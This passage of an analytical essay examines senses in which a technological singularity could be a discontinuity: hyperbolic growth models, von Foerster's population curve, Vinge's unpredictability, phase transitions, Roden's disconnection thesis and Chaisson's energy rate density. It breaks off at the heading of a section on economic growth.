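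Exponential growth, on which Kurzweil relies, has no singularity, because its doubling time is constant and no finite number of doublings reaches infinity. Jones notes that engineers would have to improve their devices by a larger percentage each year to get a singularity. The computer scientist Ed Felten likewise says in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that the doubling time would have to keep shrinking and eventually reach zero.

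A growing quantity diverges at a finite date only if its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Suppose the *n*th doubling takes 20/*n* years, so that successive doublings take 20 years, 10 years, 6⅔ years, 5 years and so on. The doubling time shrinks toward zero, but the sum of all the doubling times is infinite, so the quantity is finite on every date. (A thousand doublings take about 150 years.) If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (20 years, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on), the doubling times add up to 40 years, and the quantity is infinite after 40 years.

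### When a growth equation reaches infinity

Many models of accelerating growth come down to one equation:

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ

Here *X* is the quantity, such as a stock of knowledge, and *g* is a positive constant. The exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly the existing stock speeds up its own growth. Doubling the stock doubles its speed of growth if φ is 1 and quadruples that speed if φ is 2.

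To solve the equation, divide both sides by *X*^φ and multiply by d*t*, which gives *X*^(−φ) d*X* = *g* d*t*. Then integrate from time 0, when the quantity is *X*₀, to time *t*. For any φ other than 1, the result is

*X*^(1−φ) = *X*₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)*gt*

- If φ is below 1, the right-hand side rises in a straight line, and *X* is that line raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). The quantity keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year, and it is never infinite.
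- If φ equals 1, the integral is a logarithm instead, ln(*X*/*X*₀) = *gt*. Then *X* = *X*₀*e*^(*gt*), which is exponential growth.
- If φ is above 1, the powers are negative, and the solution is easier to read as 1/*X*^(φ−1) = 1/*X*₀^(φ−1) − (φ − 1)*gt*. The right-hand side now falls in a straight line. When it reaches zero, *X* is infinite.

Setting that last right-hand side to zero gives the blow-up date, *t*\* = 1/((φ − 1)*gX*₀^(φ−1)). The expression *gX*₀^(φ−1) is just the growth rate at the start, which we can call *r*₀, so the date simplifies to

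*t*\* = 1/((φ − 1)*r*₀)

For example, suppose a quantity starts at 100 and initially grows at a rate of 2 percent a year. If φ is 2, it equals 5,000/(50 − *t*) after *t* years and becomes infinite after 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = ½ | 100 | 121 | 156 | 196 | 222 | 225 |
| φ = 1 | 100 | 122 | 165 | 223 | 266 | 272 |
| φ = 2 | 100 | 125 | 200 | 500 | 5,000 | no value |

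After ten years the three cases differ by only a few percent, which would be hard to see in most historical data. The blow-up date is also very sensitive to φ. With φ = 1.1 the blow-up comes after 500 years instead of 50, and with φ = 1.01 after 5,000. Predicting a literal singularity this century therefore requires knowing φ fairly accurately, not just showing that it exceeds 1.

A small change in an equation can determine whether growth stays finite. In one pair of equations that Sandberg discusses, *X* starts at 1. If its relative growth rate is 1 + ln *X*, it follows a double exponential, extremely fast but always finite. If the rate is 1 + (ln *X*)², it becomes infinite at *t* = π/2. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found the faster growth hard to justify in theory. He tentatively settled for a double exponential, partly because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

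### Feedback loops that produce a date

The economist Michael Kremer obtained φ = 2 from quite ordinary assumptions about history. In his 1993 model, as Sandberg presents it, output *Y* depends on technology *A* and population *L*:

*Y* = *Y*₀(*AL*)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1

Because of α, doubling the population less than doubles output. Kremer assumes that output per person stays at subsistence level, since the population grows until it uses up any surplus. He also assumes that larger populations contain more inventors, who build on existing technology, so that d*A*/d*t* = *BLA*.

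The blow-up follows in two steps. If *Y*/*L* is constant, then *A*^(1−α) has to rise in proportion to *L*^α, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports a population about (1 − α)/α percent larger. Technology improves at the rate *BL*, so the population grows at the rate *BL*(1 − α)/α. Multiplying by *L* gives

d*L*/d*t* = [*B*(1 − α)/α]*L*²

A larger population has more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. Kremer checked the model against history and found that the population's growth rate had indeed been roughly proportional to its size. But this feedback loop works only while people have more children when output rises. Later economic models don't need this assumption. In one that Sandberg describes, the population is fixed, and past inventions and capital together can still produce a blow-up even if neither could alone.

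If the inventors are machines, the loop is no longer limited by the time children take to grow up. Suppose that AIs that do research need two years to double the speed of computers, and that they run on those computers. After the first doubling they do two years' work in one year, so the second doubling takes a year, the third six months, and so on. The total is *S* = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. The terms after the first add up to half of *S*, so *S* = 2 + *S*/2, which gives *S* = 4. This "speed explosion" therefore reaches infinite speed after four years.

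The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth two minutes. Nobody can design, make and install a new chip in two minutes. If every doubling also needs one extra month for manufacturing, the doubling times add up to infinity, so computer speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Computers would still become a thousand times faster in less than five years. This small, realistic correction therefore removes the mathematical singularity but leaves nearly all of what people hope for or fear from it.

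Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published a similar model in 1985 that includes a budget. Spending on AI adds machines to the research community, which makes computing cheaper, at first halving its cost every four years. According to Sandberg, the model reaches infinity in less than five years at one level of spending, in about 11 years at a tenth of that level, and in 21 to 22 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget therefore delays the date, but by a much smaller factor than the cut.

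The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model is faster. Thorstad reports that intelligence in it doubles after 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. The growth from a thousandfold to infinity therefore takes about three days, and someone could doubt that growth but accept the rest of the model. Thorstad doubts the rest too, because fast growth would have to continue while intelligence rose by many orders of magnitude. He points out that many quantities, such as the human population, grow fast for a time and then level off.

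### Friday, November 13, 2026

In 1960, most models of population assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles but doubted that it was true of people. People can communicate and form a coalition against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best-fitting curve:

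*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the case φ = 2. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. According to the formula, the population would become infinite at 2026.87, or November 13, 2026, with a stated margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Joel Cohen, a population scientist, told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

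The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards and found that it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so they knew that the curve was wrong for the distant past.

It was wrong at the other end too. The table compares the curve with rounded modern estimates, in billions of people.

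| Year | 1960 | 1975 | 1994 | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 54 |
| Population | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.1 |

The date when the population left the curve depends on whether one looks at its size or its growth rate. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it was 1.5 percent in 1960 and had to keep rising. The real rate was already higher, but it peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The curve's rate overtook it in the mid-1970s. By then the population was ahead of the curve in size, and it took another twenty years to fall behind. The cybernetics scholar Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the population was ahead even in 1994 on the figures used by the mathematician Brad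 Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

There is a better way to watch for it. If *N* is a hyperbola, then 1/*N* is a straight line that falls to zero at the blow-up date, and a straight line is easy to check by eye. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, drew this graph with data up to 2023. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. Yakovenko fits them with a curve that has a peak instead of a blow-up:

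*N* = *C*/√((2030 − *t*)² + 32²), where *C* is 2.63 × 10¹¹

The 32 hardly matters far from 2030, where the curve is nearly a hyperbola, but close to 2030 it keeps the denominator above zero. At its fastest growth rate, the population on this curve would take 64 years to multiply by *e*, or about 2.7. That is about the length of a human life, which Yakovenko thinks is no coincidence, because a population can hardly transform itself much faster than its members live and die.

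The predicted population peak is less certain than the slowdown in growth. Yakovenko expects a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, whereas the United Nations projections of 2019, which Thorstad cites, have the population levelling off near 11 billion by 2100. The earlier hyperbolic curve can't settle this disagreement, because it gives only a date by which growth has to change and doesn't show what happens next.

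In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) objects that von Foerster never expected an infinite population. The original article supports Rocha, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, according to Shendruk, although no one built a worldwide control mechanism.

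### Kurzweil's milestones as a hyperbola

Kurzweil has always called his curve exponential, but one of his best-known charts may be a hyperbola. It shows 27 milestones, compiled by Theodore Modis, from the first stars 10 billion years ago to the internet and the human genome, and it plots each milestone against the time until the next. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided 1 by each of these gaps to get a rate, in milestones per year. The best fit was

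rate = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)

This formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rate, and an exponential fits much worse. It means the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left until 2029. When 2,000 years were left, milestones came about once a millennium, and when 200 were left, about once a century. Korotayev then analysed a list of 20 turning points by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently and from different sources. The blow-up date for Panov's list was 2027. Korotayev was astonished that the two lists agreed so closely, and that both agreed with the population curve.

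The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Sandberg warns that we know more about recent times and that events close to us seem more dramatic. Suppose someone with no theory lists turning points from ten billion years ago, one billion, a hundred million and so on, each a tenth as old as the one before. The gaps shrink in proportion to the distance from the present, so the rate of turning points follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity around the time of writing, regardless of what happened. Modis and Panov both compiled their lists in the early 2000s. The date also depends on the method, since Panov's own calculation from his list put the singularity in 2004. Gerald Hawkins derived a date of 2053 from a formula based on five data points.

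Checking the formula against recent history is inconclusive. Adding up the rate from 2000 to the end of 2026 gives about five milestones, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution or the internet. Some readers will count five in that period and others one, because there is no rule for deciding what counts. The 99.9 percent figure has the same problem.

Korotayev doesn't expect a blow-up in 2029 either. He interprets the date as roughly marking an inflection point, after which the pace of change falls, and he thinks the slowdown began decades ago, as it did with population. The evidence for the population slowdown is strong, but his evidence for technology comes from studies published by 2018, which can't show whether the pace has picked up since.

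### Infinity as a sign of a change of regime

Physical limits are the simplest objection to a literal blow-up. According to a bound Sandberg cites, a one-kilogram system one metre in size can store at most about 10⁴³ bits. This rules out infinite growth but still allows a great deal of it, since a device that now holds a terabyte, or about 10¹³ bits, could double its storage about a hundred times before reaching the limit.

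Felten makes the stronger claim that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment below his post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the human population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, later by 0.01 percent, then 0.1 and then 1. The historical record supports Christiano. He accepts that growth rates can't rise forever, but asks whether they might still reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity.

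A more basic problem is that whether a quantity diverges depends on how one measures it. Suppose a machine takes ten minutes to do a task, and this time falls by one minute every year. The time per task falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year 10. The number of tasks per hour after *t* years is 60/(10 − *t*), which rises from 6 at the start to 12 in year 5 and 60 in year 9, and becomes infinite in year 10. Infinitely many tasks per hour means no time per task, and neither will happen, because every task takes some time. The choice of measure is even freer for technology as a whole. Jones thinks it makes no sense to suppose that any single number measures technological progress, and without such a number there is nothing to become infinite.

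The best defence of the literal reading concedes that nothing actually becomes infinite. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves of this kind to population and economic output in 2001. In a passage quoted by Sandberg, they replied that singularities are always idealisations, which don't occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". One example is the whirlpool formula, which fails where the water gives way to air. In Jones's example, the physicist Sam Edwards treated a polymer molecule as a worm that wiggles on every scale, and the infinities in his theory didn't worry him because a real molecule stops wiggling at the size of its atoms. Hossenfelder likewise told a reader of her post that when a theory of technological progress diverges, it is outside the range in which it applies.

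This reply is correct, and it answers growth theorists who reject any equation with φ above 1 because infinite knowledge is impossible. By that rule they would also have had to reject the population curve, which worked well for generations. But the reply makes the forecast unfalsifiable. Any quantity in a finite world has to leave a hyperbola before the blow-up date, so its departure is not evidence for the forecast. The date is only the latest point at which hyperbolic growth could end. For population that date was 2026, and the growth rate had peaked about sixty years earlier.

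Even if the predicted date of a singularity is correct, we can't infer from it how growth will change. Johansen and Sornette thought it quite possible that humanity would move to a "qualitatively new level", but population growth slowed instead. Another spurt of growth is also possible. In a model of cities that Sandberg describes, growth heads for a blow-up, runs short of resources and would collapse if the inhabitants didn't innovate. Each major innovation restarts growth from a larger city, so the next crisis comes sooner. The date is also uncertain. Yakovenko notes that Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three dates gave decent fits to the data up to 2000.

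### Jumps, corners and the test series

No finite set of data can show that a quantity jumped. Von Foerster and colleagues had 24 estimates of world population spanning nearly two thousand years, or about one every 80 years. Both a smooth curve and a curve that jumps between two estimates can pass through all of them. More frequent measurements would narrow the gaps but never close them.

The index in the test series doubles every 20 years until year 100, then every year until year 105, and then stays flat. The series has no jump, since it rises to 3,200 in year 100 and continues from that value. It has no blow-up either, since it never exceeds 102,400. It does have corners in years 100 and 105, where its slope changes abruptly. In year 100, the slope rises from 111 points a year to about 2,200. In year 105, growth stops and the slope falls from about 71,000 points a year to zero. Measured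 in points, the second change is more than thirty times as large as the first, although most people would have noticed the first as the start of something new. On a logarithmic scale, the two corners are almost the same size.

Both disappear with a little smoothing. Averaging each value of the index over the surrounding month makes the slope around year 100 rise over that month instead of in an instant. This changes the value for year 100 from 3,200 to about 3,222, or by less than 1 percent, and few statistics on technology or the economy are accurate enough to show such a small difference. So on the literal test, the most dramatic five years in the series contain no break that an observer could confirm.

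A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that the acceleration will continue. In year 101, the latest doubling has taken one year, and the one before it took 20. If each later doubling took 1/20 as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings together would take 1/20 + 1/400 + … = 1/19 of a year, and the index would become infinite in 19 days. In fact, each of the next four doublings takes a year, and then growth stops.

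## Discontinuity as unpredictability or as a new kind of organisation

Vinge and most of his readers used "singularity" to mean either that people will lose the ability to foresee events, or that a new kind of being or society will take over from the present one. Few people who call the singularity a discontinuity expect anything to become infinite, and Vinge wrote in 1998 that the word's greatest weakness is its suggestion of infinity, "which I certainly did not mean". He and his readers rarely said how to measure the loss of foresight or the takeover, but there are ways to do so.

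### When models fail

When Vinge predicted that people would have to discard their models, he used a metaphor from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He explained in 1998 that a singularity in that theory is a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is necessary. In the slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) added that what comes after the technological singularity is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before.

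Discarding a model doesn't always make the world less knowable. Newton's theory of gravity gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit wrong by about a hundredth of a degree per century. When physicists replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's, their predictions improved. Vinge therefore needs a further reason to think that no better model will be available.

The event horizon, which Eden and others prefer as a metaphor, gives no reason to expect prediction to fail, because a horizon only prevents observation. Nobody outside a black hole can see past its horizon, but physicists can still calculate what happens to a traveller who crosses it. If the black hole is large enough, the traveller notices nothing special at the crossing. The equations break down only at the centre. The future is always hidden from observation in this way, and people still forecast it.

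Vinge's reason is the gap in intelligence. He suggested that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson collected responses to this and other claims in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), and Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of them under the same title. Hanson himself replied that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish can't understand anything abstract, whereas people have a general language and several sciences of the mind, so they can work out a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

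Vinge admitted that he had no decisive counterargument. He had even come to find it more plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would not be much deeper than a person's but would have extraordinarily good intuition. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was confident of defending only a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and harder to know.

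### Bostrom's three claims

In his response, Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge had combined: verticality (technology advances extremely fast), superintelligence (machines become smarter than people), and unpredictability (people can't know what comes afterwards). He asked whether there would have been a singularity if the first two happened without the third. He called this question purely verbal, but said people had to settle it to avoid talking past one another.

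Vinge replied that Verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence may arrive fairly soon and that progress after that will be less understandable than before. In *Singularity*, a message to the email list that hosted part of the debate, Hanson (1998) complained that Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

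Bostrom doubted Unpredictability most. This is the claim that nobody can know what the world will be like after the singularity, which is much stronger than saying that nobody knows yet. If it were true, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good singularity, because nobody could tell which actions would help. Bostrom thought some predictions were fairly safe. He expected that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several were competing, economics would help to predict their behaviour.

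He also proposed a "track hypothesis". The makers of the first superintelligence will probably give it one of a fairly small number of plausible goals, and it will then rearrange the world to suit that goal. To predict where the world will end up, one needs to know the goal but not the steps. Similarly, a chess player facing a strong program cannot predict its moves but can rightly expect to lose. However, the hypothesis assumes that the makers give the machine the goal they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a mistake, in which case the list of plausible goals would not help predict the outcome. Even with the right goal, it might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter serves it best.

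The physicist Michael Nielsen, another participant, observed that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it highly probable. Forecasters have no foresight only if they can do no better than give every outcome the same probability. Nielsen thought this unlikely, because physics and computer science already rule out some futures, such as those with faster-than-light signals.

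### Forecast error as a measure

Forecasters can measure unpredictability by writing down their predictions and later comparing them with events. In year 100 of the test series, the doubling time falls from 20 years to one year, and in year 105 growth stops. The forecasters in this example always assume that the past year's growth rate will continue.

| Forecast made in year | Doubling time assumed | For year | Forecast | Actual | Error |
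|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 years | 105 | 3,805 | 102,400 | 27 times too low |
| 101 | 1 year | 105 | 102,400 | 102,400 | None |
| 105 | 1 year | 110 | 3,276,800 | 102,400 | 32 times too high |
| 106 | No growth | 111 | 102,400 | 102,400 | None |

The forecaster in year 100 calculates 3,200 × 2^(5/20) and misses almost all of the growth over the next five years. A year later, a colleague who has seen the index double calculates 6,400 × 2⁴ and is exactly right about year 105. The fastest growth in the series is thus perfectly predictable to anyone who knows its rate, so Bostrom was right to separate Verticality from Unpredictability. The largest error in the table comes in year 105, when growth stops, so on this test the end of the boom is a slightly bigger discontinuity than its beginning.

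Even the forecast made in year 100 can become right again. On the old trend, the index would reach 6,400 in year 120, 51,200 in year 180 and 102,400 in year 200. If the index has stayed flat until year 200, the old trend is exactly right again. A discontinuity in this sense depends on the forecaster and the method, and it can disappear over time.

The test can also distinguish Vinge's picture from Hanson's. Vinge had written of an opaque wall across the future, while Hanson saw only the usual fog, in which the view fades with distance. If forecasters can usually see ten years ahead, they will still be able to do so a decade from now if there is only fog. If there is a wall fixed at 2040, their range will shrink from ten years in 2030 to five in 2035 and one in 2039.

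The test series contains a wall of this kind. If a forecast counts as successful when it is wrong by less than a factor of two, anyone who extends the old trend succeeds up to about year 101 and then fails, whether the forecast dates from year 50 or year 99. A forecaster could therefore see 51 years ahead in year 50 but only two in year 99. Neither forecaster could have known this at the time, because people can check a ten-year forecast only after ten years. They can't confirm the wall until they are past it.

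A real test would also need an agreed list of questions and group of forecasters. The result would depend heavily on who was in the group. Alexander Chislenko, a cyberneticist who took part in the 1998 debate, thought that most people already had no useful model of how civilisation was developing, and that for them the singularity had arrived. Specialists in a field would probably reach that point later than everyone else.

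A poor forecasting score doesn't show whether the surprise was important. Stock prices regularly surprise forecasters without changing how people live. Many people who expect a singularity mean the appearance of a new kind of mind or society, which would be a discontinuity even if experts had predicted it to the day.

### What a phase transition requires

Johansen and Sornette compared a change of regime to a phase transition, and Sandberg used the term for a shift to new forms of organisation. In physics, a phase transition has an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. For iron, this is the magnetisation. Above about 770 °C, the iron's atomic magnets point in random directions and cancel out. Below that temperature, they line up even without an external magnetic field, and the iron becomes a magnet.

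As iron cools past 770 °C, its magnetisation grows continuously from zero, though very steeply at first. When water boils, by contrast, its density jumps. So a new kind of organisation can arise with or without a jump, and Templeton's point that language developed along a continuous path doesn't rule out that something new began.

Strictly speaking, a phase transition is sharp only in an infinitely large system. A simplified calculation for water shows why. Suppose that *N* molecules at normal pressure must be either all liquid or all vapour. At a temperature of *T* degrees Celsius, the odds of vapour against liquid are about

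*e*^(0.035*N*(*T* − 100))

where 0.035 comes from the heat needed to evaporate water. With 100 molecules, the chance of vapour is 10 percent at 99.4 °C and 90 percent at 100.6 °C, so the boiling point is blurred by more than a degree. With a million molecules, the same change takes about a ten-thousandth of a degree. Only as *N* goes to infinity does the chance jump from 0 to 1 at exactly 100 °C. A kettle holds so many molecules that nobody could measure the difference.

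Requiring a transition to be perfectly sharp would therefore rule out boiling, so it would be unreasonable to require this of historical transitions. But larger systems can have sharper transitions. A social transition might be fairly sharp if the outcome depends on billions of people who influence one another, but it will probably be blurred if the outcome depends on two hundred governments.

A difference between the start and the end also does not show that a transition occurred. At more than about 218 times normal air pressure, water has no boiling point. If cold water is compressed above this pressure, heated beyond 374 °C and then decompressed, it becomes ordinary steam without boiling. Likewise, a historian who finds that people ran the world in 2000 and machines ran it in 2100 would still have to look at the years in between to tell whether there had been a transition.

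The test series has no order parameter. Its growth speeds up in year 100, but the numbers don't show whether anything new came into existence. Showing that would require a second series that stayed at zero until year 100 and then rose.

### Control of control

The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin proposed that new levels of organisation arise through metasystem transitions, in which a new system begins to control systems that previously ran without it. He described the evolution of the nervous system as a chain of these transitions. Control of position is movement, control of movement in response to surroundings is irritability, control of irritability is the simple reflex, control of reflexes is learned association, control of associations is thought, and control of thought is culture.

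Sandberg considers this account largely qualitative, because the transition is undefined until someone models the systems involved. In some cases, though, an order parameter is fairly easy to find. Biologists describe the origin of many-celled organisms as a transition of this type, and the share of sterile cells can serve as its order parameter. In *Gonium*, a green alga that forms small colonies, every cell can reproduce. Its relative *Volvox carteri* has about two thousand sterile cells and only about sixteen that reproduce. Another relative, *Pleodorina*, is in between, but *Volvox* is still a different kind of organism.

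Francis Heylighen added a mechanism for growth. Better communication spreads solutions that someone has already found, which helps people to innovate further and to improve communication again. Heylighen compared this process to a model by Korotayev, which Sandberg gives as two equations for population *N* and technology *T*:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N*

d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

The population grows towards a limit, *bT*, that rises with technology. If it stays close to that limit, one can replace *N* with *bT* in the second equation, which gives d*T*/d*t* = *cbT*². This is the case φ = 2, in which *T* reaches infinity at a finite date. Real population growth slowed instead, but Heylighen argued that parents were having fewer children and investing more in each, so the children's greater skills would make up for their smaller numbers in advancing technology. This argument reconciles the model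 with slower population growth, but it also means that neither fast nor slow growth counts against the model. Heylighen expected some kind of global superorganism to form fairly soon.

Potapov (2018), in *Technological Singularity: What Do We Really Know?*, used Turchin's theory to define the singularity as the point where two regular patterns in evolution "cease to exist". The first is that systems grow exponentially in complexity between transitions. The second is that with each transition, the waiting time until the next shrinks by a constant factor and the growth rate rises by a constant factor.

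The patterns must cease, because the shrinking waits between transitions have a finite sum, and infinitely many transitions would have to happen within that time. But the patterns would also cease if progress stalled or a war destroyed civilisation, so the definition as worded doesn't distinguish a singularity from a failure. Potapov probably has only the successful case in mind. He expects growth to slow eventually, but only after the most advanced systems have become far more complex than any that exist now.

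To show that the idea is falsifiable, he predicts that another metasystem transition will probably happen within a certain time range, and that the complexity of the new system will then double in less than half a year, overtaking that of existing systems within a few decades. This is more exact than most statements about the singularity. A doubling time of half a year means growth by a factor of four every year and about a million every ten years. The test series doubles once a year at its fastest, which is too slow to meet this threshold.

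But Potapov doesn't specify a unit of complexity. His examples of exponential growth include the number of neurons in nervous systems and transistors in computers, and it is unclear how many transistors equal one neuron. Rapid growth alone is not enough either, since coronavirus cases doubled every few days in many countries in early 2020. Observers would also have to recognise the new level of control, and metasystem transitions are common; Potapov counts the internet as one with respect to computers. He suggests that the next level might be control of cultures, perhaps by computers that recommend what people read and watch, but he says the theory can't determine what the controlling system will be made of.

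His definition does have the advantage of not requiring superintelligent AI. Genetically improved scientists who improved their successors could also bring about the transition, so someone who doubts that computers can think may still accept the definition.

### Independence from human society

The philosopher David Roden's definition requires neither a higher level of control nor greater intelligence. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) starts from the Wide Human, his term for the worldwide network of people and their languages, institutions, technology and domestic animals. Anything that depends on this network to keep functioning, and contributes to it, is part of it. Mobile phones and toothbrushes are therefore "wide humans", though not members of the human species.

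A wide descendant is anything that results from a technical process caused by part of the network, or by an earlier wide descendant. It might be a genetically altered person, a copied brain or an AI. Such a descendant is posthuman if and only if

1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Roden calls this break a disconnection. The test is whether the thing can function and replicate outside the human network. Roden noted that the AI of the time failed this test because people had to build and maintain it and other human artefacts had to power it. A computer worm also fails because, although it can copy itself thousands of times without help, every copy runs on a machine that people built.

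The definition avoids arguments about human nature because it depends on what a thing can do without people, not on what it is like. In *Disconnection at the limit*, Roden (2018) presents disconnection as independent agency and admits that this raises the question of what an agent is. Roden also allows that disconnection can happen slowly and partially, much as one species splits from another.

Roden gives no measure of independence, but population biology offers one. Let *R* be the average number of working copies that a machine makes of itself without human help, including the mining, the power supply and the repairs. If *R* is below 1, one machine leads to an average total of

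1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

machines. That is 2 machines for *R* = 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99, and then the line dies out. If *R* is above 1, the line may continue indefinitely. Its chance of doing so is zero up to *R* = 1. Under the usual assumption that the number of copies varies at random around its average (a Poisson distribution), the chance is about 18 percent for *R* = 1.1, 58 percent for 1.5 and 80 percent for 2.

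This chance of survival is an order parameter. Engineers might raise *R* from 0.9 to 1.1 through many small improvements in automated factories, and once *R* passed 1, a lineage that always dies out would become one that can last. As with boiling, the threshold is perfectly sharp only in an idealised case, here a world with unlimited materials. *R* is zero for present-day machines because no factory can build another without people.

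Roden's definition depends on whether something is independent of humans, regardless of its importance. A crop plant engineered to survive in the wild would seem to satisfy the definition if it escaped, although most people would consider it just a weed. Machines might take every important decision in the world and still depend on human electricians. Roden would still count them as part of the Wide Human, while Vinge would surely say that the singularity had happened.

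Roden's account also shows how a new kind of organisation might relate to unpredictability. He expects that nobody will be able to deduce the nature of the first disconnection in advance, because it will emerge from a process that has to run its course. Once it has happened, people can observe what caused it and predict further cases of the same type. Similarly, in the test series, one year of the new growth rate is enough to make the next four years predictable.

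### Energy rate density

Unlike the others, the physicist Chaisson (2012) begins with a measurement, energy rate density, in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*. This is the energy that flows through a system per second divided by the system's mass, and Chaisson regards it as a measure of complexity. A 70-kilogram person who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts, or nearly 2 watts per kilogram. The table gives some of Chaisson's values, converted to watts per kilogram. The figures for societies are all the energy that people use divided by the mass of the people alone.

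| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 3 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| Industrial societies | 50 |
| Most developed countries today | 200 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |

Chaisson uses these figures to argue that change is accelerating but that the next step is nothing special. He thinks a technological singularity is near, but sees it as one more milestone in a series that includes the first stars, the origin of life, many-celled organisms and language. He considers the differences between complex systems to be "of degree, not of kind".

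Chaisson's numbers are easier to check than anyone else's, but it is doubtful that they measure complexity. In a comment printed with the chapter, Theodore Modis called energy rate density the best attempt he had seen to quantify complexity, but objected that nobody would believe a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. An 1,800-watt hairdryer that weighs half a kilogram has an energy rate density of 3,600 watts per kilogram, which is higher than the Boeing's.

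The measure is especially poor for tracking progress in computing. By Chaisson's figures, the ENIAC computer of the 1940s scored 6.4 watts per kilogram, the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s scored 32, and his own laptop scored 28. The laptop was at least as capable as the Cray-1 but scored slightly lower because engineers had learned to compute with less energy. A superintelligent computer might not stand out on this measure either. Chaisson acknowledges that the quantity doesn't necessarily measure intelligence.

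It also can't support the claim that there are no differences of kind. When a kettle runs at constant power, the total energy supplied to the water rises in a straight line before, during and after boiling. A record of the energy alone would therefore not show the transition, although a record of the density would show it clearly. A smooth rise in one quantity is little evidence of whether another has jumped.

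### What could decide between them

Chaisson and Potapov mean different things by complexity, so both of their predictions could come true. Chaisson measures it by energy rate density. If the energy rate density of his laptop doubled every six months, as complexity does in Potapov's prediction, each kilogram would use almost 30 megawatts after ten years, enough to vaporise it in about a second. Potapov must therefore mean something else, such as the number of components.

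One could compare the next step with earlier ones on Chaisson's scale. The table shows a rise of about threefold from hunter-gatherers to farmers, fivefold from farmers to industrial societies, and fourfold from those to the most developed countries today. Another fourfold rise would be ordinary, while a thousandfold rise would mean Chaisson was wrong. But this test is biased in his favour. Humanity used about 18 terawatts when he wrote. Using a thousand times as much would release about 15 percent as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, so the planet would become dangerously hot before energy use rose that far. Unless much of the activity moved into space, the next step would look modest on this scale even if it replaced humanity.

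The most decisive test would be whether machines can keep a lineage going without people, with *R* above 1. If they could, Roden's disconnection would have happened, regardless of the energy figures. Chaisson could accept this and still deny that the event was special, since lineages have become independent before. The strength of that reply depends on what the machines are compared with. They would resemble a new species, of which there have been many millions, in that they would have split off from a parent population. But they would also be a self-sustaining lineage that isn't made of living cells, which has no known precedent since the origin of life.

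## Discontinuity as a change in the rate of economic growth

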